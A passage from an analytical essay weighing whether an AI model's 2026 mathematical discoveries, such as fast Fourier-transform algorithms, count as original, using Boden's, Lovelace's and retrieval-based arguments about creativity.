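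The same reasoning answers a more general version of Lovelace's objection, that whatever a model writes is in some sense an instance of the definite function its weights compute. If that ruled out originality, it would rule it out for people too, assuming brains obey physical laws. Geraint Wiggins made a related point about Boden's theory in 2006. A system that changes its own rules needs some way to choose the change, so what looks like transformation at one level is exploration of possible rules at the level above. Transformation therefore doesn't require a source outside all rules.

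### What is known about the discovery

The published accounts say little about how the model found these algorithms. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) says that the average result in the October release took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and that OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of those results.

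These are averages and majorities, so they don't describe the Fourier result in particular, but they do make a blind search very unlikely. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours corresponds to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That is enough for many attempts at a proof but almost nothing compared with the number of possible circuits, so the model's guesses must have been very good.

They also make it hard to credit the algorithm to OpenAI's staff. The puns of Block's machine came from its makers, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these algorithms. Harvey remarks that the employees mostly don't understand the papers they published. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs.

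This lack of understanding affects Boden's third condition, value. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find uses for the ideas once they understand them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), which accompanied a later set of results, describes the model's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". A computer-checked proof, like the one for the November theorem, has some value even if nobody can follow it, because it settles what is true. But much of a new procedure's value to mathematicians comes from being able to use the idea elsewhere.

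Mathematicians supplied the questions, already stated precisely. The model did not have to decide that it was worth asking how much computation the Fourier transform requires. Chomsky pointed out that in ordinary speech the speaker chooses what to say, and the model made no comparable choice. A sceptic can fairly say that it originated only the answers, but the same is true of many mathematicians in their best work, and it doesn't make the answers less original.

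### What each view has to say about these cases

The general-procedure view easily explains the clock network. On this view, the natural explanation for the Fourier algorithms is that the model has learned general methods for doing mathematics, such as trying a construction, checking it and repairing what fails. But if these methods were fully general, it is not obvious why they failed on about nine in ten problems. The difficulty of the problems may be the whole reason, since a general method doesn't have to be powerful.

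On the narrow-procedures view, the model holds many specialised techniques and builds new methods from them as it works. This fits Buterin's list of parts well. But the view has always implied that the model will fail far from the stored cases. Specialists believed that the combination that worked could not exist, so the procedure that selects and joins the techniques must work far from those cases. The narrower the techniques are, the more of the achievement is due to that procedure.

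The retrieval view is the hardest to defend, but it has not been refuted. Its defenders can no longer claim that the model found a stored answer, because the literature contained no such algorithm and, for multiplication, leaned towards the opposite conclusion. They can still say, as Kambhampati does about mathematics in general, that the model recombined worked steps and that checking separated the good combinations from the bad. The old parts support this claim. So does Leech and colleagues' description of the most celebrated result in the October release, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function. They rate its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark, because the paper introduces a new sieve but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

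This defence concedes too much. Making two existing methods compatible is a large part of what mathematicians do, and Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as a form of creativity. If retrieval includes choosing, from an enormous number of combinations, one that works and that nobody expected to work, then a model can retrieve and still be original. Kronfeldner's condition supports the same conclusion, since it requires only partial independence from copied models. The lower bound in the November paper goes further, because it uses a theory of "prices" for tensors (grids of numbers with more than two directions) that comes from a companion paper in the same release.

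A retrieval theorist can also object that outsiders don't know what the internal model was trained on, and that an unpublished draft or an obscure paper might contain the decisive idea, as Gauss's did. Nothing suggests that such a document exists, and a second, quite different algorithm in November makes it less likely. Researchers could in principle use influence functions to search for one, but only OpenAI has the weights and the training text.

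A cleaner experiment would train a model only on text written before 1965 and ask it for a faster way to compute the Fourier transform. The researchers would have to exclude Gauss's collected works, because they include his own fast method, printed in Latin in 1866.
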